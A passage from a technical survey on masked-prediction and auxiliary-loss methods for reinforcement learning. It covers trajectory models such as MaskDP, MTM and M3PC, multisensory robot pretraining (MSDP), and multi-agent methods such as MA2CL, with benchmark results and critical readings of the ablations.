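*Masked Autoencoding for Scalable and Generalizable Decision Making* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduced MaskDP, which applies the idea to three simulated bodies from the Control Suite (a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped). MaskDP takes joint positions and velocities as input, not images. Neighbouring time steps, like neighbouring image patches, are highly redundant, which is a reason to mask heavily. But when the trained model is used, the number of hidden tokens depends on how far away the goal is. MaskDP therefore draws a masking ratio for each training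 sequence from a set ranging from 15% to 95%, and masks states and actions independently.

This mixture beat every fixed ratio tested. BERT's 15% did much worse than the others, 95% generally did badly, and 50% did reasonably well. Training also converged faster when the loss was computed on all tokens rather than only the hidden ones.

For their main pretraining data, Liu and colleagues trained an agent on each of seven tasks with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and recorded four million steps of its behaviour with some noise added. MaskDP received no rewards during pretraining, but the agents it learned from had been trained with them.

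MaskDP was also tested on reaching goals without further training. Given the current state and a goal from 15 to 19 steps ahead, the model filled in the actions between them, executed the first and planned again. The baselines were a plain feed-forward network and a GPT-style Transformer, both trained specifically to reach goals. On the quadruped's walking data, MaskDP came within an average distance of 15.1 of the goal, compared with 23.0 and 23.1 for the baselines. On the walker's walking data, the distances were 2.6, 5.1 and 6.0. The feed-forward network matched MaskDP on only one of the seven tasks, the cheetah's forward run.

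MaskDP's lead was clearer when it had to reach five goals in a row. It can receive all five at once, each placed at its deadline. Its results were worse when it received one goal at a time, so it does use later goals when planning how to reach earlier ones. These tests were "zero-shot" only in a narrow sense, because the start and goal states were new but came from the same bodies and the same kind of trained agent as the pretraining data.

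Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned MaskDP for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They added policy and value layers and trained with TD3 on two million steps of exploratory data labelled with task rewards. On the walker tasks, the benefit of pretraining was that the network learned faster than it did from scratch. It did about as well as a GPT-style pretrained model, and both ended up close to the best published result for plain TD3 on such data.

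### RePreM: keeping only the encoder

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RePreM*, returned to images. Their method is close to M-CURL, with two differences: actions are tokens too, and the data is a fixed set of recordings without rewards. Pretraining works like this:

1. Cut a recorded trajectory into segments of about 50 steps.
2. Pick a random state or action and mask it, often together with the next few items of the same kind, so that the network cannot simply copy the neighbouring frame. Replace masked items by BERT's recipe, as M-CURL does.
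3. Encode the images with a ResNet, a large convolutional network, and the actions with a small separate network.
4. Pass all the vectors through Transformer blocks, which predict the encoding of each masked item.
5. Train with a contrastive loss, with the other items in the segment as the wrong answers.

After pretraining, Cai and colleagues kept only the image encoder. They froze it, added a few small layers and trained those layers with Rainbow, a value-based algorithm, for 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games. They compared the resulting agent with agents that learn from scratch, including DrQ and SPR (which has an auxiliary latent-prediction loss), and with SGI, an earlier pretraining method that combines several objectives. A score of 1 matches human performance.

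| Agent | Recorded data per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | None | −0.090 | 0.000 |
| DrQ | None | 0.268 | 0.357 |
| SPR | None | 0.415 | 0.704 |
| SGI | 3 million steps, all stages of training | 0.679 | 1.149 |
| RePreM | 3 million steps, all stages of training | 0.717 | 1.298 |
| RePreM | 10 million steps, all stages of training | 0.953 | 1.970 |
| RePreM | 10 million steps, early training only | 0.774 | 1.335 |
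| RePreM | 10 million steps, random play | 0.190 | 0.289 |

RePreM scores far higher than plain Rainbow, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of masking alone. RePreM also has a much larger encoder, and it pretrains on millions of recorded steps that aren't counted in the 100,000. SGI is the better comparison because it uses the same amount and kind of data, and RePreM's lead over it is modest.

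Cai and colleagues combined the frozen encoder with SAC, another standard algorithm, on five Control Suite tasks. This combination beat APV, a pretraining method that also keeps its world model, on four of them. It scored 799 to APV's 420 on the quadruped's walking task but lost on the running task, 579 to 698. Tasks for the same body shared one encoder despite their different rewards, which is some evidence that the representation isn't tied to a single task. Cai and colleagues also pretrained on 24 Atari games and reported useful transfer to two held-out games, Alien and Freeway, though two games are a small test.

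The ablations used the three-million-step dataset, where the full method had a median of 0.717. Predicting raw images and actions instead of their encodings cut the median to 0.107, a larger drop than pixel targets caused in MLR. MaskDP predicts raw states successfully, but its states are 18 to 79 numbers describing the body, with no background to reproduce. Shortening the segments from 50 steps to 10 lowered the median to 0.322. Fine-tuning the encoder instead of freezing it lowered the median to 0.512, which Cai and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning quickly erasing what the encoder had learned.

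### MTM: one network in several roles

*Masked Trajectory Models for Prediction, Representation, and Control* (Wu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2023) added the return-to-go as a third kind of token, so most of MTM's pretraining does use rewards. It also changed the mask. MTM hides a random share of the tokens, up to 60%, then picks a token and hides it and all later ones. In the cart example, it might hide $s_2$ at random, then pick $a_3$ and hide everything from there on. The network has to predict $a_3$ from the past alone, as it will when it acts. Across several environments, this mask matched or beat purely random masking for return-conditioned control.

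The main test was D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning, where a score of 100 matches an expert. Its locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, each with recordings of different quality. MTM, used directly as a return-conditioned policy, averaged 78.7 over nine datasets. CQL and IQL, two specialised offline algorithms that learn value functions, averaged 77.6 and 77.0. The Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from left to right given a desired return, averaged 74.7, and plain behaviour cloning averaged 51.9.

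Wu and colleagues also listed RvS, a feed-forward network that receives only the current state and the desired return, at 71.7. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reran RvS on the same nine datasets in *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and it averaged 78.0. Differences in tuning and evaluation can evidently account for most of MTM's lead over a network with no sequence model. These locomotion tasks are probably too easy to show whether masked pretraining helps.

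Wu and colleagues concluded that one set of MTM weights can match or outperform specialised networks in several roles. Their detailed results support this best for return-conditioned control. On Walker2d recordings that mix medium and expert behaviour, MTM scored 110.2 and a specialised feed-forward network scored 110.5. For ordinary behaviour cloning on the same data, MTM scored 75.6 and the specialised network scored 108.5. As an inverse dynamics model, MTM had a larger error than the specialised network on all 12 datasets for Walker2d, HalfCheetah and a simulated robot hand. Its forward predictions were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the specialised network's.

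MTM has an advantage when recordings are incomplete, because it can treat missing data as masked. Wu and colleagues removed the actions from all but 1% of the data. Adding the action-free recordings to training did not always help. They succeeded by using the model twice, first to predict future states from the desired return and then to infer the actions leading to those states.

MTM can also provide state representations for another algorithm. Wu and colleagues pretrained it without rewards on exploratory recordings of a walker, then trained TD3 offline on MTM's encoding of each state. TD3 learned to stand, walk and run faster than it did from raw states. On walking, it needed only a tenth of the training budget to pass the level at which ordinary TD3 plateaued. This is rare evidence of better final performance, though it comes from one task with one body, and the pretraining data came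 from the same body. Fine-tuning the encoder worked better than freezing it, the reverse of RePreM's result with images.

### How much depends on the recordings

In RePreM's results, pretraining on ten million steps of random play produced a worse agent than DrQ, which used no recordings. Random play probably rarely reaches the later parts of a game, so the encoder trains on little of what a good player would see there. Moderately poor data was much less of a problem, since recordings from early training still gave a median of 0.774.

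Goal reaching seems to tolerate poor data better than imitation does. When Liu and colleagues replaced their near-expert data with exploratory behaviour and recordings of agents still in training, MaskDP's advantage over the goal-trained baselines grew. Clumsy movement is a poor example to copy, but it still shows how a body responds to its motors. Imitation also did worse in MTM's tests on recordings from an agent still learning to control the one-legged Hopper. MTM scored 29.5 when it imitated the average behaviour and 93.0 when the researchers specified a high return. However, specifying a return requires reward labels, and a policy that imitates the recordings can't be expected to do much better than the best of them.

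### Acting forward in time

During pretraining, a bidirectional model often receives tokens from after the gap, but when it acts, it has no future tokens apart from any goal it has been given. Carroll and colleagues measured one consequence in their maze. When they doubled the model's memory from 5 to 10 time steps, the reward of a GPT-style imitator rose from 2.66 to 2.74, while that of a bidirectional one fell from 2.66 to 2.47. MaskDP, pretrained on 64-step sequences, likewise fell behind a GPT-style model on the cheetah when it had to continue a movement for more than 64 steps. For offline reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues switched MaskDP to causal attention, so its use matched its pretraining less closely.

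Zeng and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the mask should resemble the situation in which the agent acts. They pretrained a Transformer on sequences of states, froze it and passed its summary to a small policy network trained by imitation. In one of their tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze, and the recordings contain mostly partial or indirect routes. They compared five schemes for hiding and reconstructing states:

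| Scheme | Success, given the goal | Success, without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Past only, nothing hidden | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Past only, randomly masked | 36.6% | 33.2% |
| Past and future, both randomly masked | 32.0% | 36.2% |
| Past visible, whole future hidden | 76.2% | 10.0% |
| Past randomly masked, whole future hidden | 78.2% | 16.0% |

The two columns differ in whether the pretrained Transformer received the goal. Hiding the entire future more than doubled the success rate over random masking, but only with the goal. With random masks, the network can fill many gaps from visible neighbours, so it has less need to work out a route. Without the goal, the predicted future could lead anywhere in the maze, and the policy did worse than with a summary of the past. The best value-based baseline reached 50.0% on this maze, so the gain here is much more than faster learning.

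### Planning with several masks: M3PC

In most of the work above, each task has one mask. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *M3PC*, combined several masks to make a pretrained trajectory model plan before each action, with no further training. Their model has the same kinds of token as MTM, plus rewards, and it outputs a distribution over actions instead of a single value. Each decision takes these steps:

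1. With the return-conditioned mask, sample a number of candidate action sequences.
2. Reveal each candidate's actions and let the model fill in the resulting states.
3. Let the model fill in the rewards $r$ and the return-to-go $g$ along each predicted path.
4. Estimate each candidate's value. With $n$ steps of predicted rewards, the estimate is

$$\hat{G}_n = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n g_{t+n} ,$$

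and the final value $U$ is a weighted average of these estimates over different $n$.

5. Weight each candidate in proportion to $e^{\xi U}$, where $\xi$ sets how strongly to favour the best, and execute the weighted average of their first actions.

If two candidates have values of 10 and 12 and $\xi = 1$, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88. The Transformer fills in all future steps in parallel, so a longer horizon does not require more passes through the network.

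On six D4RL datasets, planning raised the summed score of the same pretrained model from 372.8 to 395.9. It helped on every dataset, but the gain on three was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Replacing the predicted return-to-go with a separately trained value function, a conventional reinforcement-learning component, raised the total to 429.8, compared with 401.0 for IQL.

Wen and colleagues then let the agent practise for 200,000 steps, sampling among the candidates to explore. The total rose to 530.8, against 422.7 for an online version of the Decision Transformer. Joint pretraining also seems to matter, because when they trained one network only as a policy and another only as a world model, planning with the pair did little better than the policy alone.

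For goal reaching, M3PC first fills in a path of states to the goal and then infers the actions along it, much like MTM's two passes over recordings without actions. This made the simulated walker do the splits and the cheetah flip over, though neither movement appeared in the recordings. The single goal-reaching mask did not reliably work on these tasks. MaskDP had succeeded with such a mask, but its goals came from the kind of behaviour it had trained on. Because M3PC's horizon is short, the researchers also had to supply a chain of intermediate goals. On a real robot arm, M3PC picked up a can in 70% of trials, against 50% for the Decision Transformer.

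M3PC works only with compact state readings, but more recent models bring the same flexibility to images. The *Unified Video Action Model* (2025) uses masked training so that one network can act as a robot policy, a video generator, and a forward and inverse dynamics model without fine-tuning for each. *SilentWAM* (2026) plans by filling in fully masked segments over several passes. Independent random masking rarely produces such segments, so SilentWAM deliberately includes them in training. Wu and colleagues hid everything after a chosen point to address the same mismatch between training and use.

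Masks can also divide a scene by object instead of by time. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026), a video model predicts how objects respond when it is shown the robot's motion, and generates the robot's movements when it is shown an object's desired motion. MaskMA, which pretrains on recorded team play, similarly masks across agents.

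## Masked touch, force and joint readings in robots: MSDP

MaskDP and MTM hide moments in a recorded sequence. A robot that handles objects has several sensors recording at once, so researchers can also hide one sensor's readings and train a network to infer them from the others. A camera shows where things are, while joint sensors measure the robot's posture and movement (proprioception). Touch and force sensors register contact, often when the robot's hand blocks the camera's view.

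In *The Power of the Senses*, Sferrazza, Seo and colleagues (2023) introduced M3L, which hides parts of a camera image and of 32 by 32 maps of contact forces, then reconstructs both. The reconstruction error serves as an auxiliary loss alongside PPO. They tested the trained agents in simulation on new peg shapes, a door with ten times the friction and a cube of twice the mass. M3L matched or outperformed a policy trained end to end. Training the encoder with touch also helped a policy that received only camera images.

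A map of contact forces is like an image in that neighbouring cells tend to be related. A wrist force sensor or a set of joint angles supplies only a few numbers, so a model has much less neighbouring data to use when filling in masked values.

### MSDP's two objectives

Krohn, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Multisensory Pretraining for Contact-Rich Robot Reinforcement Learning*, combined a camera with sensors of this smaller kind, and used masking for pretraining instead of as an auxiliary loss. Their method is MultiSensory Dynamic Pretraining, or MSDP. In simulation, one observation consists of 14 joint readings, four force readings of six numbers each, and a 64 by 64 colour image. The camera therefore supplies 12,288 numbers and the other sensors 38. Pretraining works like this:

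1. A small convolutional network turns the image into many embeddings, each covering one region. Linear layers encode the force and joint readings.
2. Each embedding receives a learned code for its sensor and position.
3. As in the masked autoencoder for images, a Transformer encoder receives only a random subset of the embeddings, and a decoder outputs the readings of every sensor.

MSDP comes in two versions. MSDP-R reconstructs the current observation, and MSDP-P predicts the next one from the current observation and the action. With $\tilde{o}_t$ for the partly hidden observation and $\Phi$ for the encoder and decoder together, the losses are

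$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = \lVert o_t - \Phi(\tilde{o}_t) \rVert^2 , \qquad \mathcal{L}_{P} = \lVert o_{t+1} - \Phi(\tilde{o}_t, a_t) \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose a peg sometimes presses against the rim of a hole, so that the force is 10 newtons in half the samples and 0 in the other half. If the force reading is masked and the network doesn't use the other sensors, its best constant prediction is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 on every sample. To reduce this error, it must infer from the image and the joint positions whether the peg is touching the rim. The joint positions also determine where the arm is, which helps the network fill in masked parts of the image. If nothing were masked, MSDP-R could copy each reading to the output without relating the sensors to one another.

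Krohn and colleagues never hide the whole image, because it is the only global view of the scene. The position of an untouched cube can't be inferred from the other 38 numbers, so without any of the image the best prediction would be a blur over all its possible positions. They also mask the image's embeddings instead of its pixels. A pixel mask could remove a small object completely. Neighbouring embeddings are computed from overlapping regions of the image, so the unmasked ones may retain some trace of the object.

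### What the policy and the critic receive

After pretraining, Krohn and colleagues freeze the encoder and stop masking. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic) on the encoder's output. The encoder produces one vector per embedding, but each network needs a single vector of fixed size.

The critic gets its vector from an attention layer with one learned query $q$. Each embedding supplies a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and with $d$ for the length of the keys, the result is

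$$z_{\text{critic}} = \sum_i w_i v_i , \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}} .$$

The weights change with the situation, and in the cube-pushing task they concentrated on the cube and its target. The critic's loss trains this layer.

The actor receives a plain average, taken first over the image embeddings and then over the sensors. If the image had 64 embeddings and the force and joint sensors had one each, a single average would give force a weight of 1/66, while averaging in two stages would give it 1/3. This imbalance is a common problem. *Tactile-Guided Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that vision can dominate learning because it carries much more data.

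Krohn and colleagues gave the actor no attention layer because one might destabilise training. They cite *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found that separate actor and critic networks specialise in different information. That study covered only on-policy algorithms such as PPO, while MSDP uses SAC, which is off-policy and reuses old experience. An ablation on the cube task gives more direct support, since this design learned faster than versions using averaging, concatenation or a single summary embedding.

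### Simulated and real tasks

The simulated tasks were inserting a triangular peg, pushing a cube of varying mass, closing a drawer gently, and inserting a peg with two arms. Krohn and colleagues added noise to the camera image in the peg task. They pretrained each encoder on 30,000 random samples, then ran reinforcement learning for 500,000 steps, with 12 runs per agent.

The paper compares MSDP with three other ways to combine sensor data. Concat joins the sensors' features and passes them through a small network. PoE, a product of experts, gives more weight to sensors with less uncertain estimates. VTT uses a Transformer and compresses its output into one vector. All three baselines were pretrained to reconstruct observations, but without masking.

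MSDP inserted the peg about 80% of the time after 200,000 steps, while the baselines struggled to do so consistently. It also learned to push the cube much faster than they did. The drawer task gave no clear result, which Krohn and colleagues blame mainly on the simulator. On the two-armed task, both MSDP and PoE reached optimal performance. Krohn and colleagues did not test MSDP without masking, and the baselines also differ from it in architecture, so the results support the whole design but don't show how much of the gain comes from the masks.

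In the sensor ablations, vision alone never reached a high success rate on the peg task. Without the force sensor, the robot pressed hard against the hole, which could damage real hardware. Every combination of sensors eventually solved the cube task, but the agent with all of them finished about 30% faster than the one with only vision. As with M3L, pretraining on all sensors improved a policy that later received only images.

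On a real Franka arm, pretraining used about 3,000 samples from 20 demonstrations and some undirected play. The robot then practised for 6,000 steps and was rewarded only for success. Data collection, pretraining and practice took less than 55 minutes in total. The demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer during practice, so the agent learned the task from them as well as from the 6,000 steps.

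Both versions of MSDP beat the baselines on the real peg task, and using the force sensor raised success by 14% on both real tasks. On the real cube task, MSDP-P failed to learn a suitable representation, while MSDP-R and the unmasked VTT both achieved high success rates. Krohn and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of predicting images from so little data and without a history of observations. Each method was run only three times on this task, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

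They then tested the trained MSDP-P policy on the peg task under conditions absent from training, with 20 trials for each. It succeeded in every trial under back lighting, front lighting and flashing coloured lights, in 95% with the camera partly blocked, in 90% with a less stiff arm controller, and in 80% when external forces acted on the robot. These rates are high, but there are no matching figures for the baselines, and none of the conditions disabled a sensor completely.

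### Training a policy to cope with missing sensors

Other researchers have masked sensors to prepare policies for sensor failures. They usually mask the policy's input during training and train it to choose good actions, without reconstructing what was masked. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), an early example, dropped whole sensors at random. The resulting policy performed slightly worse when all sensors worked, but coped much better with partial failures. In *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, Skand and colleagues (2024) trained policies to handle failures of both joint sensors and cameras without a significant loss of sample efficiency.

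Masking sensor readings works best where sensors overlap. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained a controller for a fusion device with 114 magnetic sensor channels. Each channel had a 30% chance of being switched off for a whole training episode. The controller performed nearly as well as one trained for a fixed set of working sensors.

A walking robot has fewer sensors, but it can also use their past readings. *Masked Sensory-Temporal Attention for Sensor Generalization in Quadruped Locomotion* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned 49 numbers from each of the last 15 time steps into 735 tokens and removed a random share of them. The network learned to imitate the actions of a teacher that had access to the simulator's full information. On smooth slopes, the network earned 101% of the teacher's reward with complete data and 99% with half the tokens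 missing. On upward stairs, the figures were 95% and 87%.

When the researchers replaced missing readings with a learned token instead of removing them, the policy still earned 99% on smooth slopes with half the data missing, but only 25% with complete data. Kaiming He and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch with images when they fed mask tokens to the encoder.

### Pretraining a walking robot without images

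Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Robot Motion Control*, pretrained on body readings alone. Their idea is that every task on the same robot requires knowing which motor commands produce a given movement. They therefore trained an inverse dynamics model $I$, which does the same job as the inverse-dynamics mask in the cart example. The missing item is always the action, so there is no random masking. The loss is the absolute error

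$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \lVert I(x_{t-K:t},\, a_{t-K:t-1},\, \Delta x_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is 33 numbers describing the body's velocity, its orientation and its 12 joints, $\Delta x_{t+1}$ is their change at the next step, and $K = 4$ sets the length of the history. For example, if a knee moved by 0.1 radians, the model must output the command that moved it, given how the robot was already moving.

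The 5.3 million training samples came from a policy that explored a simulator. The policy's main reward was the disagreement among five inverse dynamics models, which led it toward movements the models hadn't yet learned. It also received some general rewards and penalties, such as those for collisions and high torques, but no reward from the later tasks.

Fan and colleagues then copied the model's history encoders and main layers into both the actor and the critic. They replaced the output layers, as well as the part that had received $\Delta x_{t+1}$, which became a new encoder for the task's observations. A direct connection from this encoder to the new output layers lets the network bypass the pretrained layers where they don't help. All of these weights keep changing during reinforcement learning, unlike those of MSDP's encoder.

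The tests used seven simulated tasks and one four-legged robot, the ANYmal-D. The baseline in the table is the large network started from random weights. The table compares it with the pretrained version of the same network and with a plain network about a quarter of the size. "Iterations" is the number needed to reach 90% of the baseline's final performance.

| Task | Final performance, pretrained | Final performance, plain | Iterations, pretrained | Iterations, plain |
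|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | +10.1% | +0.5% | −33.1% | −28.7% |
| Manipulation with a foot | +6.3% | +0.2% | −42.0% | +5.0% |
| Parkour walk | +0.7% | −0.8% | −35.3% | −18.7% |
| Climb up | 0.0% | 0.0% | −20.6% | +22.5% |
| Climb down | +27.7% | +6.5% | −43.2% | −11.4% |
| Crouch | +1.8% | +1.8% | −57.3% | −29.5% |
| Jump | +5.9% | +11.1% | −49.3% | −53.0% |
| Average | +7.5% | +2.8% | −40.1% | −16.3% |

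Pretraining speeds up training on every task, although the iteration counts leave out the exploration data, which Fan and colleagues had to collect only once. The gain in final performance is less even, with climbing down accounting for more than half of it. Without that task, the average gain is about 4%. "Final performance" means mean reward on the first two tasks and the difficulty of terrain the robot had reached on the other five. The averages omit failed runs, including three of the random-start network's five attempts at jumping. No pretrained run failed in this comparison, so pretraining probably made training more reliable than the table shows.

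The inverse dynamics model's typical error was 40–50% of the size of the commanded movement, but the model still gave the policy a useful start. Pretraining both the actor and the critic worked better than pretraining either one alone. Data from early training on the foot task worked nearly as well as the exploration data, so the elaborate exploration scheme may not be essential.

### What a few dozen numbers can predict

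Low-dimensional readings can be useful training targets, but the relations that help predict them are between sensors or across time rather than between neighbouring patches. MSDP can predict force because the camera and joints provide evidence of contact. Fan and colleagues' model can predict an action because the states before and after it show its effect. Neither study shows that random masking is necessary or what share of such readings is best to hide.

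Joint readings alone can reveal the slope of the ground or contact with an object. In *Blind Dexterity* (2026), a real humanoid robot walked and withstood pushes with a policy that received only joint positions and velocities, from which it could infer the slope. In *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, Miller, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found that when a simulated arm had to find a ball by touch, an agent without touch sensors eventually did as well as one with them, because a gap between the commanded and actual joint positions revealed contact. But when a simulated hand had to roll two balls around each other, the agent without touch sensors failed completely, because the balls moved mostly sideways, which barely disturbed the joints.

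Miller and colleagues also compared auxiliary losses for agents with joint readings and on-off contact sensors, without masking any of them. Reconstructing touch alone worked far better than reconstructing touch and joint readings together on the two-ball task, but reconstructing both worked better on the search task. The best loss overall was forward dynamics, which predicts the encoded observation several steps ahead. Combined with a larger store of recent experience for the auxiliary loss, it raised the average in simulation from 5 to 17 rotations in ten seconds. The larger store accounts for a substantial part of that gain.

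## Predicting masked teammates as an auxiliary loss: MA2CL

A network can infer a robot's masked sensor reading from the others because the readings contain overlapping information. Teammates' observations also overlap because the agents share one environment. Two agents often observe the same object from different positions, and each agent's actions affect what its teammates observe next.

If a StarCraft unit A sees its teammate B three squares to the east and an enemy five squares to the east, the enemy must be two squares east of B. A's observation is enough to fill in that part of B's, but it contains no information about an enemy that only B can see. A teammate's observation is therefore partly predictable, like a missing patch of an image, and training an encoder to predict it encourages the encoder to keep information that matters to more than one agent.

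### How MA2CL works

M-CURL hides moments in one agent's experience. In MA2CL (Multi-Agent Masked Attentive Contrastive Learning), Song, Feng and colleagues (2023) hide agents instead. With a team of four drones, one update of their auxiliary loss works like this:

1. Draw a time step $t$ from the replay buffer, with the observations $o_t^1, \dots, o_t^4$ and actions $a_t^1, \dots, a_t^4$ of the whole team.
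2. Pick one or more agents at random to mask. The main experiments mask one. If it is drone 3, replace $o_t^3$ and $a_t^3$ with the same drone's observation and action from the previous step, $o_{t-1}^3$ and $a_{t-1}^3$.
3. Pass all four observations through the encoder that the policy uses, then through a small extra network.
4. Attach each agent's action to its vector, and add a code for the agent's identity.
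5. Feed the four vectors to an attention model, which predicts the current latent features $\hat{y}_i$ of each agent.
6. Encode the four true observations with slowly updated copies of the encoder and the extra network. This gives the targets $y_i$.
7. Adjust the networks so that the prediction for drone 3 picks out drone 3's target from the four.

With $M_i = 1$ for a masked agent and 0 for the others, $N$ for the number of agents and $W$ for a learned matrix, the loss is

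$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} M_i \log \frac{e^{\hat{y}_i^\top W y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat{y}_i^\top W y_j}} .$$

The wrong answers are the teammates' features at the same moment. A network that couldn't tell the four drones apart would have a loss of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the right drone scored 2 higher than each of the others, the loss would be $\ln(1 + 3e^{-2}) \approx 0.34$.

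MA2CL has no pretraining phase. The agents gather experience with their current policy, and each update minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$, with $\lambda = 1$. Both losses train the encoder from the start. After training, the agents no longer need the attention model or the slow copies.

MA2CL's auxiliary loss can change what an agent retains from its own observation, but it can't give the agent information it lacks when acting, such as a teammate's observation. Under MAPPO, for example, each agent's encoder receives only that agent's observation during both training and execution. Only the attention model combines information from several agents.

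Replacing an observation with an older one, as in step 2, is also an unusual way to mask. It keeps the encoder's input realistic, unlike the mask tokens that He and colleagues tried with images. But a drone's view usually changes little in one step, so the old observation may be enough to pick the right target out of four without information from the teammates.

### Drones, divided bodies and StarCraft

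The image-based tests used Multi-Agent Quadcopter Control, a simulator in which each of four drones receives a 64 by 48 pixel image from its own camera. In the Flock task, the first drone must hold a fixed position and each of the others must line up with the one ahead. A following drone $i$ receives the reward $-(y_i - y_{i-1})^2$, where $y_i$ is its position along one axis, so its reward depends directly on a teammate's position. In LeaderFollower, the other drones must stay close to the first. Song and colleagues ran each task in two versions, one in which the policy sets the motor speeds directly and one in which it gives commands to a conventional flight controller.

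The tests without images covered 12 SMAC scenarios and eight Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, in which each agent observed its own joints and those of its immediate neighbours.

Song and colleagues added MA2CL to two base algorithms, MAPPO and the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). MAT's encoder processes the whole team's observations together, and its decoder then chooses actions one agent at a time, using the choices already made. Its agents therefore share information even when they act, so the MAT results don't show how well MA2CL works under decentralised execution. The baselines included each algorithm on its own and with MAJOR, an earlier auxiliary loss that predicts the team's future.

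| Tasks | MA2CL on MAT | MA2CL on MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Drones (4) | Best on 3, level on 1 | Best on all 4 |
| Multi-Agent MuJoCo (8) | Ahead of plain MAT on all 8 and of MAJOR on 7 | Ahead of plain MAPPO on all 8 and of MAJOR on 7 |
| SMAC (12) | Best on 9 | Best on all 12 |

Song and colleagues published these results as learning curves from five runs per task, with no table of final scores, so readers can easily count MA2CL's wins but can't get exact margins. The curves stop after 2 million steps for the drones and after between 1 and 20 million for SMAC with MAT. Within those limits, MA2CL usually learned faster and ended higher.

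The improvement was larger on MAPPO than on MAT. Song and colleagues attribute this to MAT's encoder, which already combines the agents' observations and so leaves less for the auxiliary loss to add.

Like M-CURL's results, the drone results lack a comparison with image augmentation. Song and colleagues suggest that a team's varied observations reduce the need for augmentation, but they did not test this. Given Li and colleagues' single-agent results, a comparison with augmentation would have been a useful control.

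### Information from teammates and from the past

MA2CL's ablations give some idea of where the gain comes from, although the main ones use a single task, Flock with the flight controller.

When Song and colleagues masked three or all four of the drones, performance fell slightly but stayed above the baseline. With all four masked, every input is one step old, so the attention model has no current information from any teammate. Predicting the team's present from its immediate past was therefore enough to help.

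They also tried the opposite, replacing the masked drone's observation with zeros, which removes its past view and leaves the network to rely mainly on its teammates. The agents again did better than the baseline but worse than with the standard method. Random noise gave about the same result as zeros, and adding noise to the previous observation gave a result between these and the standard method's. The drone's past view and the information from its teammates both seem useful, but the agents still beat the baseline when one is missing.

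Masking with zeros doesn't completely rule out a shortcut. The network still receives the masked agent's identity code and the other three drones' features, so it could find the right target partly by elimination. This is less of a concern given another ablation, in which Song and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the cosine loss used in latent prediction, which has no wrong targets to eliminate. Performance fell but remained above the baseline.

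Leaving the actions out of the attention model's input reduced sample efficiency, but leaving out the identity codes had only a slight effect. A small $\lambda$ made results worse. Masking with observations from two, three or four steps earlier still beat the baseline.

### Three relatives with different targets

In *Sample-efficient multi-agent reinforcement learning with masked reconstruction*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) masked parts of each agent's observation rather than whole agents. Their method, M-QMIX, sets a random 20% of the numbers in an observation to zero. An encoder with recurrent memory processes the result, and a predictor is trained to match the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives the full observation. The target is latent, and the loss is MLR's cosine loss up to a constant factor.

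M-QMIX also has no pretraining phase, because it adds this loss to QMIX's own from the start of training. The auxiliary loss applies to each agent separately and does not relate one agent to another.

On 11 SMAC scenarios, with eight runs each and mostly half the usual number of steps, M-QMIX did clearly better than QMIX on eight, including all six of the harder ones. The size of the gain varied. In corridor, M-QMIX's win rate came close to only 10%, while QMIX's stayed at zero. Masking 20% of the features worked better than masking 40%, 60% or 80%, though every ratio beat QMIX. Kim and colleagues compared the ratios on only three scenarios, chosen because M-QMIX already had a clear lead there, so the results probably overstate how reliable the method is at high ratios.

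MAJOR (2023), which shares three authors with MA2CL, extends the single-agent latent-prediction method SPR with a joint transition model that predicts all the agents' future latent representations, without masking. This trains the encoder to anticipate how the team's situation will change. MA2CL also trains the encoder to relate the agents' views at one moment. MA2CL outperformed MAJOR in most of the tests above, which suggests that relating the views helps. But the ablation that masked all four drones, leaving no current information from teammates, also beat the baseline, which complicates that explanation.

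Huh and Mohapatra (2024), in *Representation Learning For Efficient Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined raw and latent targets. Their method, MAPO-LSO, has two groups of losses:

- The first group mainly uses raw targets. From its own latent state, each agent predicts every agent's observation, action and reward, and whether the episode will continue. This group also includes CURL's contrastive loss.
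- The second group mainly uses latent targets. It contains a masked-agent loss taken from MA2CL and a forward model that predicts the team's next latent state. It also has an inverse model, whose target is the team's actions.

The agents can exchange encoded observations before acting, so their latent states may contain information from teammates even during execution.

Huh and Mohapatra added these losses to four algorithms, including MAPPO, on 18 tasks from the VMAS simulator and five tasks with teams of robot arms. They tuned each algorithm without the new losses and kept the same settings after adding them, which if anything favours the baselines. The average return at the end of training rose by 35.68%. They also report reaching the baselines' best return with "285.7% less samples". Since a reduction can't exceed 100%, this presumably means that the baselines needed about three or four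 times as many.

Their ablation on the VMAS tasks gives the best available comparison between the two kinds of target:

| Auxiliary losses | Best normalised return |
|---|---|
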